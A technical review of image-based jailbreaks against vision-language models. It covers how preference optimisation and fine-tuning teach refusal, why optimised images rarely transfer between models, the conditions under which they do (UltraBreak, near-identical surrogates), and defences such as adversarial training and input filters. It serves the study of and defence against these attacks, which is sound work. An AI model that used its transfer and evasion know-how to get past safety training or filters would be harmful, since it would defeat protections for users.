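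In one comparison, Rashid and Dasu changed only the model, repeating their plain-image test on GPT-5.5 with the same images, judge and scoring they had used for GPT-5.2. The ASR fell from 8.8% to 3.3% on JailbreakV and from 3.0% to zero on Reddit-NSFW. On Forbidden Recipe it fell from 9.3% to 6.7%, a difference of only two answers. But a filter in OpenAI's API had stopped every blocked input before the model could respond. The results therefore show that the service became harder to attack, but they don't show whether GPT-5.5 itself is better at refusing.

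Wei, Li and colleagues provide better evidence of a real decline. They compared open models on the same HADES requests, and most of the decline had happened by the time Qwen2-VL came out in 2024. But their requests kept the harmful words in the typed prompt.

HADES normally moves the harmful keyword from the typed text into the image. Azulay and colleagues' version succeeded on 25.0% of requests at the first attempt with Qwen3-VL 32B, about ten times the rate on the 8B model in the other study. The models, requests and judges all differ, so the gap could have several causes, but it is what one would expect if Qwen3-VL had learnt to refuse harmful text more reliably than harmful images.

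## How preference optimisation teaches refusal of harmful images

Developers who want a model to refuse harmful images as reliably as harmful text can include such images in its safety training. In preference optimisation, each training example consists of an image, a question about it, a better answer and a worse one. If the image shows a home-made weapon and the question asks how to build it, the better answer might be a refusal and the worse one a set of instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would train the model on the refusal alone, making the instructions less likely only indirectly.

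Preference optimisation teaches a model whatever distinguishes the better answers from the worse ones, whether or not that concerns safety. According to *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025), most preference optimisation of VLMs has aimed to make them more helpful, especially by reducing false statements about images, and few researchers have used it to prevent harm. A model can therefore be trained this way on images without learning to refuse harmful ones.

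### RLHF: training against a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the reward r. If x is the image and question, y⁺ the better answer and y⁻ the worse one, the loss is

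−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between the rewards into a probability that y⁺ is the better answer. Suppose the reward model gives the refusal a reward of 1 and the weapon instructions a reward of 2. The difference is −1, so the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the two rewards, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

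The VLM then answers the training questions, and the reward model scores its answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the VLM's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the VLM might otherwise learn to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

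### DPO: training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. As *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) describes it, developers collect the preferences and then train the VLM on them directly. They keep a frozen copy of the original VLM as a reference and measure how far the trained model has moved from it:

Δ = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)] − [log π(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)]

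loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Here π is the probability the trained model gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability the reference model gives the same answer. Δ is how much more training has raised the log-likelihood of the preferred answer than the rejected one. The constant β controls how quickly the loss falls as Δ grows.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so Δ = 0 and the loss is −log(½) ≈ 0.693. Suppose training then raises the log-likelihood of the refusal by 2, making it about 7 times as likely, and lowers that of the harmful answer by 3, making it about 20 times less likely. Then Δ = 2 − (−3) = 5, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.474.

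The loss falls more slowly as Δ grows, by 0.05 per unit of Δ at the start, 0.038 at Δ = 5 and less than 0.001 at Δ = 50. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model doesn't yet separate well.

DPO can make a preferred refusal less likely, because its loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-likelihood. Δ would also be 5 if the refusal's log-likelihood fell by 1 and the harmful answer's fell by 6. Both would then be less likely than before training, and some third answer would be more likely. Developers can counter this by adding an SFT loss, which directly rewards making the preferred answer more likely.

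### SPA-VL: preferences chosen by a model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *SPA-VL*, a large dataset of safety preferences for VLMs. They searched a public image collection for pictures related to 53 kinds of harm and had Google's Gemini models write up to three questions about each picture. Twelve VLMs answered the questions. For each question, the team selected two answers from models with different safety ratings, and GPT-4V chose the better one for harmlessness and helpfulness. GPT-4V judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, to reduce bias towards either position.

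The training set has 93,258 questions about 31,894 images. GPT-4V chose the preferred answer in each pair, a job done by human labellers in RLHF, and people agreed with its choices in 94% to 98% of the pairs the team checked. Few pairs offer a clear choice between a refusal and a harmful answer. An automated classifier marked only 42% of the rejected answers as unsafe, and it also marked 12% of the preferred ones as unsafe.

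The team trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on these pairs, once with DPO and once with PPO. They trained the projector and the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Test | Before | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, typed question | 34.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | 7.7% | 0.6% | 0% |
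| MM-SafetyBench, written phrase | 22.6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture and phrase | 17.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| AdvBench (text only) | 98.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| AdvBench, told to agree | 99.8% | 0% | 2.1% |
| HarmEval, the team's own test | 44.2% | 0% | 0% |

Both methods brought the rates close to zero, but the "before" figures should be read with caution. Zong and colleagues measured 6.5% on AdvBench for LLaVA-1.5 7B, compared with 98.1% in this table. The two teams may have used different system prompts or scoring rules. The typed questions also worked better than any of the images, whereas Liu and colleagues had found the opposite with the same benchmark and model. In this test, the model had little image-specific weakness before training, so there was little for the training to fix.

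DPO worked much better with more training pairs. The average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench was 18.8% after training on about 1,000 pairs, 4.5% after 5,000 and 0.6% after 30,000. The mix of answers also mattered. In one comparison, the model was trained on about 10,000 pairs each time and tested on AdvBench requests that told it to agree. It complied with 65% of them when all the training answers came from the three safest models, 61% when they came from the five least safe, and 6.5% when they came from all twelve. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs to be trained on both good and bad answers, as one would expect of a method that learns from contrasts. But the full set was also more varied, which could explain some of the improvement.

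Most of the improvement came from training the language model. In a test using DPO on 30,000 pairs, training only the language model lowered the MM-SafetyBench average to 1.6%, and training the projector as well lowered it to 0.6%. The team suggests that a trained projector helps the model detect harmful content in images. The percentages are consistent with a set of 168 questions, so this difference is only a few answers per kind of input.

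The model's win rate on HelpEval, the team's test of helpfulness, also rose as the training data grew from 100 to 90,000 pairs, from 24% to 51% with DPO and from 19% to 71% with PPO. In one published example, the DPO model gave a brief refusal when asked for a degrading way to mark a birthday, while the PPO model refused and then suggested kinder ways to celebrate. Answers like that may be why PPO scored higher. But the judge considered both safety and helpfulness, so these scores don't measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

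### MM-RLHF: preferences chosen by people

For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 people spend two months ranking answers to about 30,000 questions, which gave over 120,000 comparison pairs. Only 1,999 of the questions were about safety, and the rest covered ordinary tasks with images and video. The team trained three models with a version of DPO that uses a larger β for pairs in which a reward model scores one answer much higher than the other. They also added an SFT loss, so their results don't isolate the effect of DPO.

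Each cell in the table gives the rate of unsafe behaviour before and after training.

| Test | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | InternVL2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typographic jailbreaks | 5.8% → 0% | 26.3% → 35.2% | 10.5% → 7.4% |
| Multimodal jailbreaks | 41.2% → 8.3% | 42.2% → 27.7% | 43.2% → 43.2% |
| Jailbreaks with explicit images | 80.1% → 24.2% | 97.5% → 81.6% | 81.2% → 64.7% |
| Targeted adversarial attacks | 37.0% → 40.0% | 54.0% → 35.0% | 56.0% → 50.0% |
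| Average of all such tests | 40.2% → 13.9% | 65.4% → 47.1% | 46.6% → 38.9% |

Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that training cut the average rate of unsafe behaviour by 65% in the 7B model, and by 28% and 17% in the two smaller models. They write that training cut unsafe behaviour by at least half, but their averages support that only for the 7B model.

The 0.5B model became more vulnerable to typographic jailbreaks, even though it refused more of them (27.5%, up from 17.0%). Presumably it gave fewer answers that were neither refusals nor harmful. The training also improved its reading of text in images, so it may have understood some requests it had previously misread. Preference training that makes a model more capable can make some attacks work better unless refusals improve at least as much.

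After training, the 7B model resisted typographic and multimodal jailbreaks much better but did slightly worse against targeted adversarial attacks. This fits the earlier finding that sensitivity to optimised inputs is a more general weakness than failing to refuse, although the 0.5B model improved against the targeted attacks.

### VLGuard: supervised fine-tuning alone

For VLGuard, Zong and colleagues chose 2,000 training images (977 harmful and 1,023 safe) and had GPT-4V write instructions and answers. Each harmful image came with one instruction and an answer explaining what was wrong with the image. Each safe image came with two instructions, one harmless and one harmful, each with a suitable answer. This made about 3,000 examples, with no preference pairs.

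A model trained on these examples can't do well by refusing whenever it recognises a particular image, because every safe image appears with a request the model should fulfil. The model therefore learns from contrasts between examples, even though the training method never compares two answers to the same request.

Developers can mix VLGuard into a model's normal visual training or add it afterwards. Zong and colleagues report that fine-tuning on it greatly reduced the success of several black-box attacks, in many cases almost to zero, with little or no loss of helpfulness. This result and Li and colleagues' fine-tuning on HADES images both suggest that SFT can be enough.

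### How much the images contribute

The dramatic results with SPA-VL don't necessarily show that the model learnt to recognise harmful images. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* criticises the dataset because its questions seem to work without its images. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) adds that the images mostly show safe scenes. If a typed question is offensive by itself, a model can learn to refuse it without using the picture.

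Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSBench*, found the same problem in the benchmarks. They used an automated judge to assess whether each image and question were harmful together, and whether the question was harmful by itself. In four common test sets, almost every pair the judge flagged as harmful was also flagged without the image. In SafeBench, for instance, it flagged 54.8% of the pairs with the image and 54.4% without it.

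VLSBench is a set of 2,241 image-question pairs in which the typed question is innocuous and the harm depends on the image. One pair combines a picture of drugs and syringes with a vague question about getting fast results. GPT-4o judged each answer and counted it as safe if it refused or gave an adequate warning.

The table shows how LLaVA-1.5 7B performed after Hu and colleagues trained it in several ways. The middle columns give the share of safe answers, so higher is better. The JailbreakV column covers requests with a text jailbreak added, and VLSafe is another test set with harmful typed questions. MM-Vet measures general ability with images.

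| Safety training | JailbreakV | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% | 29.8 |
| SFT with images | 66.1% | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% | 25.8 |
| DPO with images | 96.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 27.0% | 27.4 |
| PPO with images | 77.5% | 96.4% | 99.7% | 35.5% | 17.9 |
| SFT on text only | 93.2% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% | 30.6 |
| DPO on text only | 85.9% | 90.6% | 98.0% | 14.0% | 30.2 |

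Models given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on text alone scored over 95% for safety on SafeBench and VLSafe, and also on JailbreakV when its results were averaged with those for requests that had no text jailbreak. A model can evidently score well on these benchmarks without learning anything about harmful images. On VLSBench, where the model has to use the image, text-only training helped much less than training with images.

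The SafeBench result provides little evidence about the original FigStep attack, whose typed prompt is neutral. Hu and colleagues describe a version in which the typed question repeats the content of the image. Text-only training should help with that version but may not help with the original.

The results on VLSBench also depend heavily on the model. Qwen2-VL 7B gave safe answers 13.8% of the time before safety training, 67.4% after SFT on text and 78.4% after SFT with images, so text alone was enough for most of the gain. Most of the safe answers were warnings, and after SFT with images the model refused only 15.6% of the requests outright. Still, refusals learnt from text seem to carry over to images much better in Qwen2-VL than in LLaVA-1.5.

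A typed safety instruction improved LLaVA's safety more than any of this training did. On a sample of 500 VLSBench requests, it raised the share of safe answers from 6.6% to 44.5%. As on MM-SafetyBench, the model could recognise much of the harm once told to look for it, so safety training must partly teach the model when to use that ability.

### Preference optimisation compared with SFT

On LLaVA, preference optimisation with images did better than SFT with images on VLSBench and much better on JailbreakV. This is not clear support for Rashid and Dasu's explanation, because the SFT model learnt from VLGuard's roughly 3,000 examples, while the DPO and PPO models learnt from 30,000 SPA-VL pairs. In SPA-VL's own results, the number of pairs alone can make the difference between almost no improvement and almost complete safety on a benchmark.

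The text-only results suggest that the training data explain much of the gap between SFT and DPO with images. On JailbreakV, SFT with images reached 66.1% and DPO with images reached 96.1%, but SFT on text alone reached 93.2%, so SFT can teach a model to resist most of these attacks if it has suitable examples. Among the text-only models, DPO did worse than SFT on the first three tests and equally well on VLSBench, so these results don't suggest that DPO is the better method.

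The advantage also disappears on Qwen2-VL, where SFT with images reached 100% on the same JailbreakV requests and DPO with images reached 97.1%. Qwen2-VL's earlier training may have included preference optimisation, in which case SFT might only have strengthened existing refusals. Even so, the result would still mean that a developer could extend those refusals to images with SFT.

The comparison between PPO and DPO is the best evidence in the table that the training method matters, because both used SPA-VL pairs. PPO scored 8 points higher on VLSBench and 19 points lower on JailbreakV, so neither was better overall. The differences between them are as large as those between preference optimisation and SFT, and a general claim about preference optimisation would obscure them.

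In a clean test, researchers would use the same images and questions to train one copy of a model with SFT on the preferred answers and another with DPO on the preferred and rejected answers, then repeat both without the images. SPA-VL has the data for this, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues compare their trained models with the original LLaVA and other existing models. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) compares SFT on text with SFT on images in several open models. It does not test DPO, and its text-only version leaves the projector unchanged, so the two versions differ in more than their data.

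Rashid and Dasu base their explanation mainly on the usual order of training and on how finished models behave. They also trained Llama-4-Scout with a version of DPO extended to split images, but this tested whether DPO can repair a remaining weakness, not which part of Meta's training had taught the model to refuse intact images.

Controlled studies support the claim that preference optimisation can make an open VLM refuse most harmful requests in older image benchmarks, but supervised fine-tuning can do the same. Neither method has been shown to be necessary, and for many of these benchmarks the training doesn't need to include images.

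### What developers disclose

Public documents about frontier models give much less detail about training than these academic papers do. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* reports no specific training step for refusals. The *GPT-5 System Card* includes more about OpenAI's general approach but does not describe a separate stage of safety training on images.

OpenAI presents safe-completions as an alternative to refusal training, which can be brittle when a user's intent is unclear. Safe-completions focuses on whether the answer is safe, which could help against image attacks because they often hide the intent. Weapon instructions are equally dangerous whether the request came as text or a picture, so a model trained not to write them might need less training on each form the request can take. This benefit is plausible, but OpenAI does not claim to have measured it.

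OpenAI ran controlled experiments comparing safe-completions with refusal training. It reports that safe-completions improved safety, especially for requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and led to less severe failures and much more helpful answers. But the experiments didn't vary whether the training included images, so they don't show what effect including images has. GPT-5's small lead over o3 on the image test doesn't show this either, because the two models differ in many other ways.

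Reasoning before answering may also help models refuse harmful images. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning to think before they answer, and says this helps them follow its safety policies. A model that first works out in words what a picture shows could then apply what it learnt from text. However, reasoning doesn't reliably make VLMs safer. On VLSBench, LLaVA-CoT, an open reasoning model built on Llama 3.2 Vision, gave safe answers to 12.3% of requests, compared with 26.3% for the model it was built on.

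These disclosures fit several explanations of why GPT-5 and its successors resist older attacks. To show whether preference optimisation on images was responsible, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it and publish the results. Neither the GPT-5 nor the Qwen3-VL document contains such a comparison.

### The cost in over-refusal

Safety training can also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. If every preference pair contains a harmful request and the preferred answer is always a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing everything, because no example penalises a mistaken refusal. Developers can prevent this by adding pairs in which the request is harmless and the helpful answer is preferred to a refusal.

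The same problem arises with SFT. Zong and colleagues warn that a model trained afterwards on VLGuard alone may become too cautious, even though VLGuard includes harmless instructions, and they recommend mixing in some ordinary helpful examples.

A safety score alone doesn't show whether a model refuses well or no longer works. In an extreme case from Hu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 7B gave safe answers to 99.8% of SafeBench requests after training with unlearning, a text-only method meant to make harmful answers less likely. But it scored zero on MM-Vet and on MME, another test of general ability, where its output had become repetitive.

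The other methods lowered MM-Vet scores less, and the drops don't clearly favour either SFT or preference optimisation. PPO with images gave LLaVA its best VLSBench result but lowered its MM-Vet score from 29.8 to 17.9. On Qwen2-VL, SFT with images lowered the score from 53.8 to 30.3, while DPO with images lowered it to 45.4. A lower score can mean that the model refused more questions or answered them less well, so these figures are only indirect evidence of over-refusal.

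The MM-RLHF results suggest that a model can become safer without losing general ability. LLaVA-OneVision 7B improved on most general tests, including conversation and mathematics, while its unsafe behaviour fell by almost two thirds. The large share of ordinary questions in the training data probably helped, since the model learnt from them to give better answers rather than to refuse.

When Rashid and Dasu extended DPO to split images, mistaken refusals on 1,000 harmless requests with several images rose from 0.8% to 1.4%, an increase of about six requests. They used only 1,000 safety examples, though, and estimate that developers typically use between 10,000 and 80,000, so the increase could be quite different with full-scale safety training.

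## Why an image optimised on one model rarely works on another

Attackers don't have access to a closed model's gradients, so they have to optimise the image on an open model, called the surrogate. If such images seldom transfer to other models, they will usually fail on a closed model even if it has had little or no safety training.

### A search for transferable images

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transferred between more than 40 open VLMs. Most came from Prismatic, a family of research models that pairs various vision encoders with various language models. The team built 18 more with newer language models such as Llama 3 Instruct. The variety of combinations let them check whether transfer depended on the models sharing a particular part.

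"Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models" optimised images in the usual way, to make harmful answers more likely, and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and how useful the answers were. The first experiment attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on in fewer than 500 gradient steps, and also worked on requests not used in the optimisation. But the images had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

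Optimising on several models at once had helped earlier attacks on image classifiers and text-only models, so Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images on three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. They suspect that images give the optimisation too much freedom. An image may have room for features that work on each of the eight models without having any that work on VLMs in general.

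In one experiment, a jailbreak image transferred partially between models that were nearly identical. Four VLMs started from the same encoder, language model and projector weights, and differed only in whether their training included extra data. An image optimised on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model.

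Further training of the same model also weakened the attack. The team optimised an image on a VLM after one pass through its training data, then tested the image on later versions of that VLM. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the score of about 30% without an attack.

Images transferred well only when the team optimised them on a group of eight models very similar to the target, and scores then came close to the maximum. An attacker would need many near-copies of the target to do this, and nobody outside the company has these for a closed model. The attack is more realistic against open models, because people publish many fine-tuned versions of them.

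One target resisted even images optimised on the group of eight models. Its developers had trained the projector alone before training it together with the language model, while the attacked models had gone straight to joint training. That small difference stopped the transfer completely, which suggests that transfer depends heavily on the projector.

### What the white-box results say about safety training

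Optimised images jailbroke VLMs built on safety-trained language models, such as Llama 2 Chat, about as quickly as VLMs whose language models had no safety training. Safety training of the language model therefore did not protect a VLM from these images when the attacker had white-box access.

That conclusion covers only small models with no safety training as VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues list 11 families of open VLMs from the period, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, and mark all of them as lacking such training. Turning a language model into a VLM may also have weakened any refusals it already had. The experiments therefore don't show whether preference optimisation with images would have helped. Rashid and Dasu measured white-box success rates of at most 40% on Qwen3-VL and Llama-4-Scout, which suggests that newer models are harder to attack even when the attacker has their gradients.

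The failures to transfer say even less about safety training, because they occurred whether or not the target's language model had any.

### Why text attacks transfer better

Text attacks do transfer between VLMs. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised text strings on pairs of Prismatic models and tested each string, without an image, on 14 others. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, and tended to be higher on models that shared a language model with the attacked pair. Text optimised on other models succeeded every time on some of these VLMs, so strong refusals can't be the general reason images fail to transfer within this family.

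Gupta and colleagues think the difference lies in where an attack acts. Typed words are the same input for every language model. The vectors that an image produces belong to one model's internal representation, and another model may represent the same things quite differently. They illustrate this with two networks that always give the same output. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) with H numbers and computes its output as

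f(x) = w · φ(x)

Suppose one network computes the output w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input x and w is a vector of weights. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so the networks give the same output for every x, and any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs. But if an attacker adds δ to the representation itself, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ).

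Suppose Q is a random rotation and the attacker has chosen the best δ for the first network. For large H, the average size of the effect on the second network, as a share of the effect on the first, is about

√(2 / (πH))

With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a seven-billion-parameter language model, this is about 1.2%. The effect also goes in the wrong direction half the time.

This picture is simplified, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, since real models don't differ by random rotations. It also can't be the whole explanation, because attackers change pixels, which are a shared input just like words, and pixel attacks on image classifiers do transfer.

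Their measurements on VLMs are more direct evidence. No pair of models they compared represented the same 100 images similarly after the projector. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attacks did transfer. An attacker can't do this to a closed model, which accepts only images, but the result supports the idea that differences between projectors stop the attack.

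Similar representations also helped attacks transfer between text-only models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three data sets and saved 13 versions, whose representations remained very close. Attacks on the input vectors transferred well among these versions, though they had mostly failed to transfer between independently trained models.

Some researchers argue that models represent the world in more similar ways as they grow, and Gupta and colleagues point out that this could make image attacks transfer more easily. Their experiments cover only VLMs that attach a separate encoder to a language model, but they cite another study that found no transfer between versions of Chameleon, which processes images and text together from the start. A mismatch between projectors therefore can't be the only cause of poor transfer.

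### Claims of successful transfer

Niu and colleagues reported better transfer in 2024, claiming that images optimised on three versions of MiniGPT-4 also worked on other open VLMs. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this, because the study counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success and gave no success rates for the same requests without the attack. The reported success rate on LLaVA, about 25%, was roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their models with no attack. When they gave LLaVA the prompt from one published example without the image, it wrote almost the same harmful answer.

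A later attack, UltraBreak, was tested with better controls. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, attribute poor transfer to overfitting. If each possible image is a position in a landscape and the loss is the height there, optimisation moves the image to a low point. Another model has a somewhat different landscape, so an image at the bottom of a narrow pit may be on high ground there, while an image in a wide valley is more likely to stay low. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, similarly found that jailbreak images rely on features specific to one model and lie in steep regions of the loss.

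UltraBreak restricts the image to patterns that don't depend on exact pixel values, and aims for answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. The restrictions lowered the attack's success rate on SafeBench from 90% to 82% on the surrogate, Qwen2-VL 7B, but raised it from 27% to 60% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The images contain shapes that look like letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer because VLMs of all kinds learn to read text, which would make UltraBreak's images a little like typographic ones.

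UltraBreak also changes the typed prompt, so a fair test has to separate the prompt's effect from the image's. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, judged by a classifier built for HarmBench.

| Target | Plain request | Changed prompt, no image | Changed prompt and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B (surrogate) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
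| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| Kimi-VL | 4.4% | not tested | 30.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

The image clearly transferred to Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, raising the success rate by 28 to 62 percentage points over the prompt alone. GLM-4.1V comes from a different developer than the surrogate, so the transfer extended beyond one model family. On LLaVA-1.6, nearly all of the attack's success came from the prompt. The 52% average success rate that Cui and colleagues report for models other than the surrogate includes LLaVA-1.6, so it overstates the image's contribution.

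The same study confirms that an older attack, the joint image-text method by Wang, Ji and colleagues, transfers badly. The attack succeeded on 98% of SafeBench requests to the surrogate but on an average of only 20% with the five other models. Plain requests succeeded 41% of the time on those models, so the attack made them less likely to give a harmful answer.

On closed models, the gains from UltraBreak were small or absent:

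| Target | Plain request | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The first three are small or older models, and Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of that test. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 50 requests, so each gain amounts to only five to seven answers. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, though it is less likely that all three are. Some of the gain may also come from the changed prompt, which was tested separately from the image only on open models. On GPT-5 the difference is a single answer, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the attack did worse than the plain request.

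Cui and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the difference in size between the surrogate and these frontier models. Among open models, the attack did transfer better from a larger surrogate and worse to a larger target. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also have had more safety training with images than the smaller models, and these results can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

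*Seeing No Evil* (2026) presents another attack that aims to improve transfer. It reports that images optimised on Qwen-VL succeeded on average 17% to 35% of the time on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 6% to 12% for an older method. As the UltraBreak results show, such figures mean little without the success rate of the same requests when no attack is used. Still, the two sets of results suggest that transfer is difficult but possible, and that some of the older failures came from weak methods.

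### What poor transfer can't explain

Poor transfer is enough to explain why older optimised images fail on closed models. It doesn't explain a change since 2023, because these images transferred badly from the start, so closed models had little room to improve against them.

Poor transfer also can't explain a fall in success rates for readable images or for images optimised on the target itself. Any such fall has to come from the model, a filter, or a difference in testing.

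### Training models to withstand optimised images

Developers who publish their weights can't rely on poor transfer, because an attacker can download the model and optimise an image on it directly. The main defence is adversarial training, which includes the attack in the training process. At each step, the developer first looks for a change to the image that makes the model's answer as bad as possible, then adjusts the model to give the correct answer anyway:

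minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, q, y) ], with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the correct answer and L is the loss on that answer. The inner maximisation simulates a white-box attacker. It also makes training require much more compute, because every training step includes a multi-step attack.

Many defences make only the vision encoder more robust, then put it into an existing VLM. The new encoder has to produce nearly the same features as the old one, or the rest of the VLM can't use them properly. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead trained LLaVA-1.5 7B around an encoder that had already been trained on a very large scale on attacked images and their captions.

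The table compares several versions of that model on ordinary images and under the strongest attack in the study, which is designed to make answers wrong rather than harmful. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions and are not percentages.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5 7B | Captions, ordinary | Captions, attacked | Questions, ordinary | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
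| Standard encoder, adversarial training of the VLM | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| FARE, a robust encoder kept close to the standard one | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder with large-scale adversarial training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the VLM | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The best defence lowered the caption score by about 8% and accuracy on ordinary questions by five percentage points. Under attack, the model still lost more than half of its caption score. Most of the protection came from the encoder. Adversarial training of the VLM added a little protection when the encoder was robust, but with the standard encoder it damaged the model and gave no protection.

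Malik and colleagues tested these defences against an adaptive attack that used the defended model's gradients, but the results still depend on the strength of the attack. The best model's caption score was 43.5 under this attack and 65.3 under a weaker version, so a stronger attack might lower it further.

The tests in the table also limited each pixel value to a change of about 3% of its range, but a user attacking a model for themselves can ignore that limit. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik and colleagues, 2025) allowed changes of up to half the range in white-box jailbreak attacks and found that its robust models produced much less toxic text, without any training on jailbreaks. Threats and attacks on identity groups remained a problem for every model tested.

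*Robust-LLaVA* models also had the lowest attack success rate on HADES, but this may not mean that they were better at refusing. HADES puts a harmful keyword in the image as text, which a model must read to answer the request, and a robust encoder can make a model worse at reading. In Malik and colleagues' tests, two large robust encoders with a final round of training on image classification cut accuracy on questions about text in ordinary images from 43% to between 21% and 23%.

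A robust encoder keeps small changes to the pixels from altering what the model recognises. In principle, this shouldn't stop an attack like FigStep, which depends on the model recognising the text correctly. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) targets jailbreaks more directly. It introduces SafeMLLM, which applies adversarial training to the multimodal model as a whole, and tests it against optimised images, two text attacks and FigStep.

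Adding random noise to each image before the model processes it is a defence that takes much less compute. Malik and colleagues found that noise raised the standard model's performance under attack from almost nothing to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on ordinary images. The defence still worked when the attacker knew about the noise and optimised the image to work on average across many noisy copies, but it failed against a fully adaptive attacker with white-box access. Noise therefore offers little security for a model whose weights anyone can download.

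## Filters around the model

Commercial VLM products may use filters to check an image before the model receives it and to check the answer before the user sees it. A blocked request looks much the same from outside whichever part of the product stopped it, so a closed model's low attack success rate (ASR) could come from the filters rather than from any change in the model.

Filters can work at three points. Software can extract any text in an uploaded image and check it as if the user had typed it. A classifier can check the image and the typed prompt together, and another can check the model's answer.

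### Reading the text in an image

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) gives an early account of such a filter. In addition to checking the typed prompt, OpenAI ran images through a text-recognition tool and calculated moderation scores for any text the tool found.

This kind of filter can catch typographic images if their wording is openly harmful. It can't catch images with no readable text, such as a harmful scene without words or an image optimised to look like noise. Attacks that disguise the written request, such as MML, would probably get past it too.

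OpenAI also trained the model itself to refuse harmful combinations of text and image. It took text requests for illicit help from its existing data, had GPT-4 pick the two most harmful phrases in each, and replaced those phrases with images from the web. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's own tests. So at least one developer had included images in its safety training by 2023, although the images were harmful only in combination with the text. GPT-4V had been through RLHF, but its system card doesn't specify whether OpenAI used these image examples in RLHF or in supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

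OpenAI then tested the model and its refusal system together on screenshots of requests they should refuse, and the combination met the company's internal target of a 100% refusal rate. The 97.2% and 100% rates come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the refusal system added.

Even with both protections, GPT-4V gave prohibited answers to about a third of Gong and colleagues' FigStep requests, perhaps because a moderation tool is less likely to flag a list heading than the plain requests in OpenAI's screenshots.

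### Classifying the whole request

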